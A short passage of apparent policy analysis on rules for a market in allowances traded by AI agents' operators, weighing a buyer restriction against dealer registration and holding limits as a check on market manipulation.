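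Under the strictest safeguard, only operators with activity to cover could buy allowances. This would keep out pure speculators and make it harder for trouble in financial markets to reach the portal. Tomašev and colleagues discuss a related idea, a special currency that would partly insulate agents' dealings from the rest of the economy. They suggest agents might exchange this currency for a budget of computation or real-world actions, and such a budget would resemble an allowance.

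This rule would still let the most likely manipulators trade. A, which withholds allowances in Hahn's model and fakes offers and trades with itself in the examples above, has plenty of activity to cover. The rule would remove the dealers that small operators rely on, as most European factories rely on banks, and the outside traders who can outbid a large buyer that bids low. The agency could instead admit dealers that register, reveal who owns them and accept a holding limit. It would then need the full ban only if their trading proved harmful.
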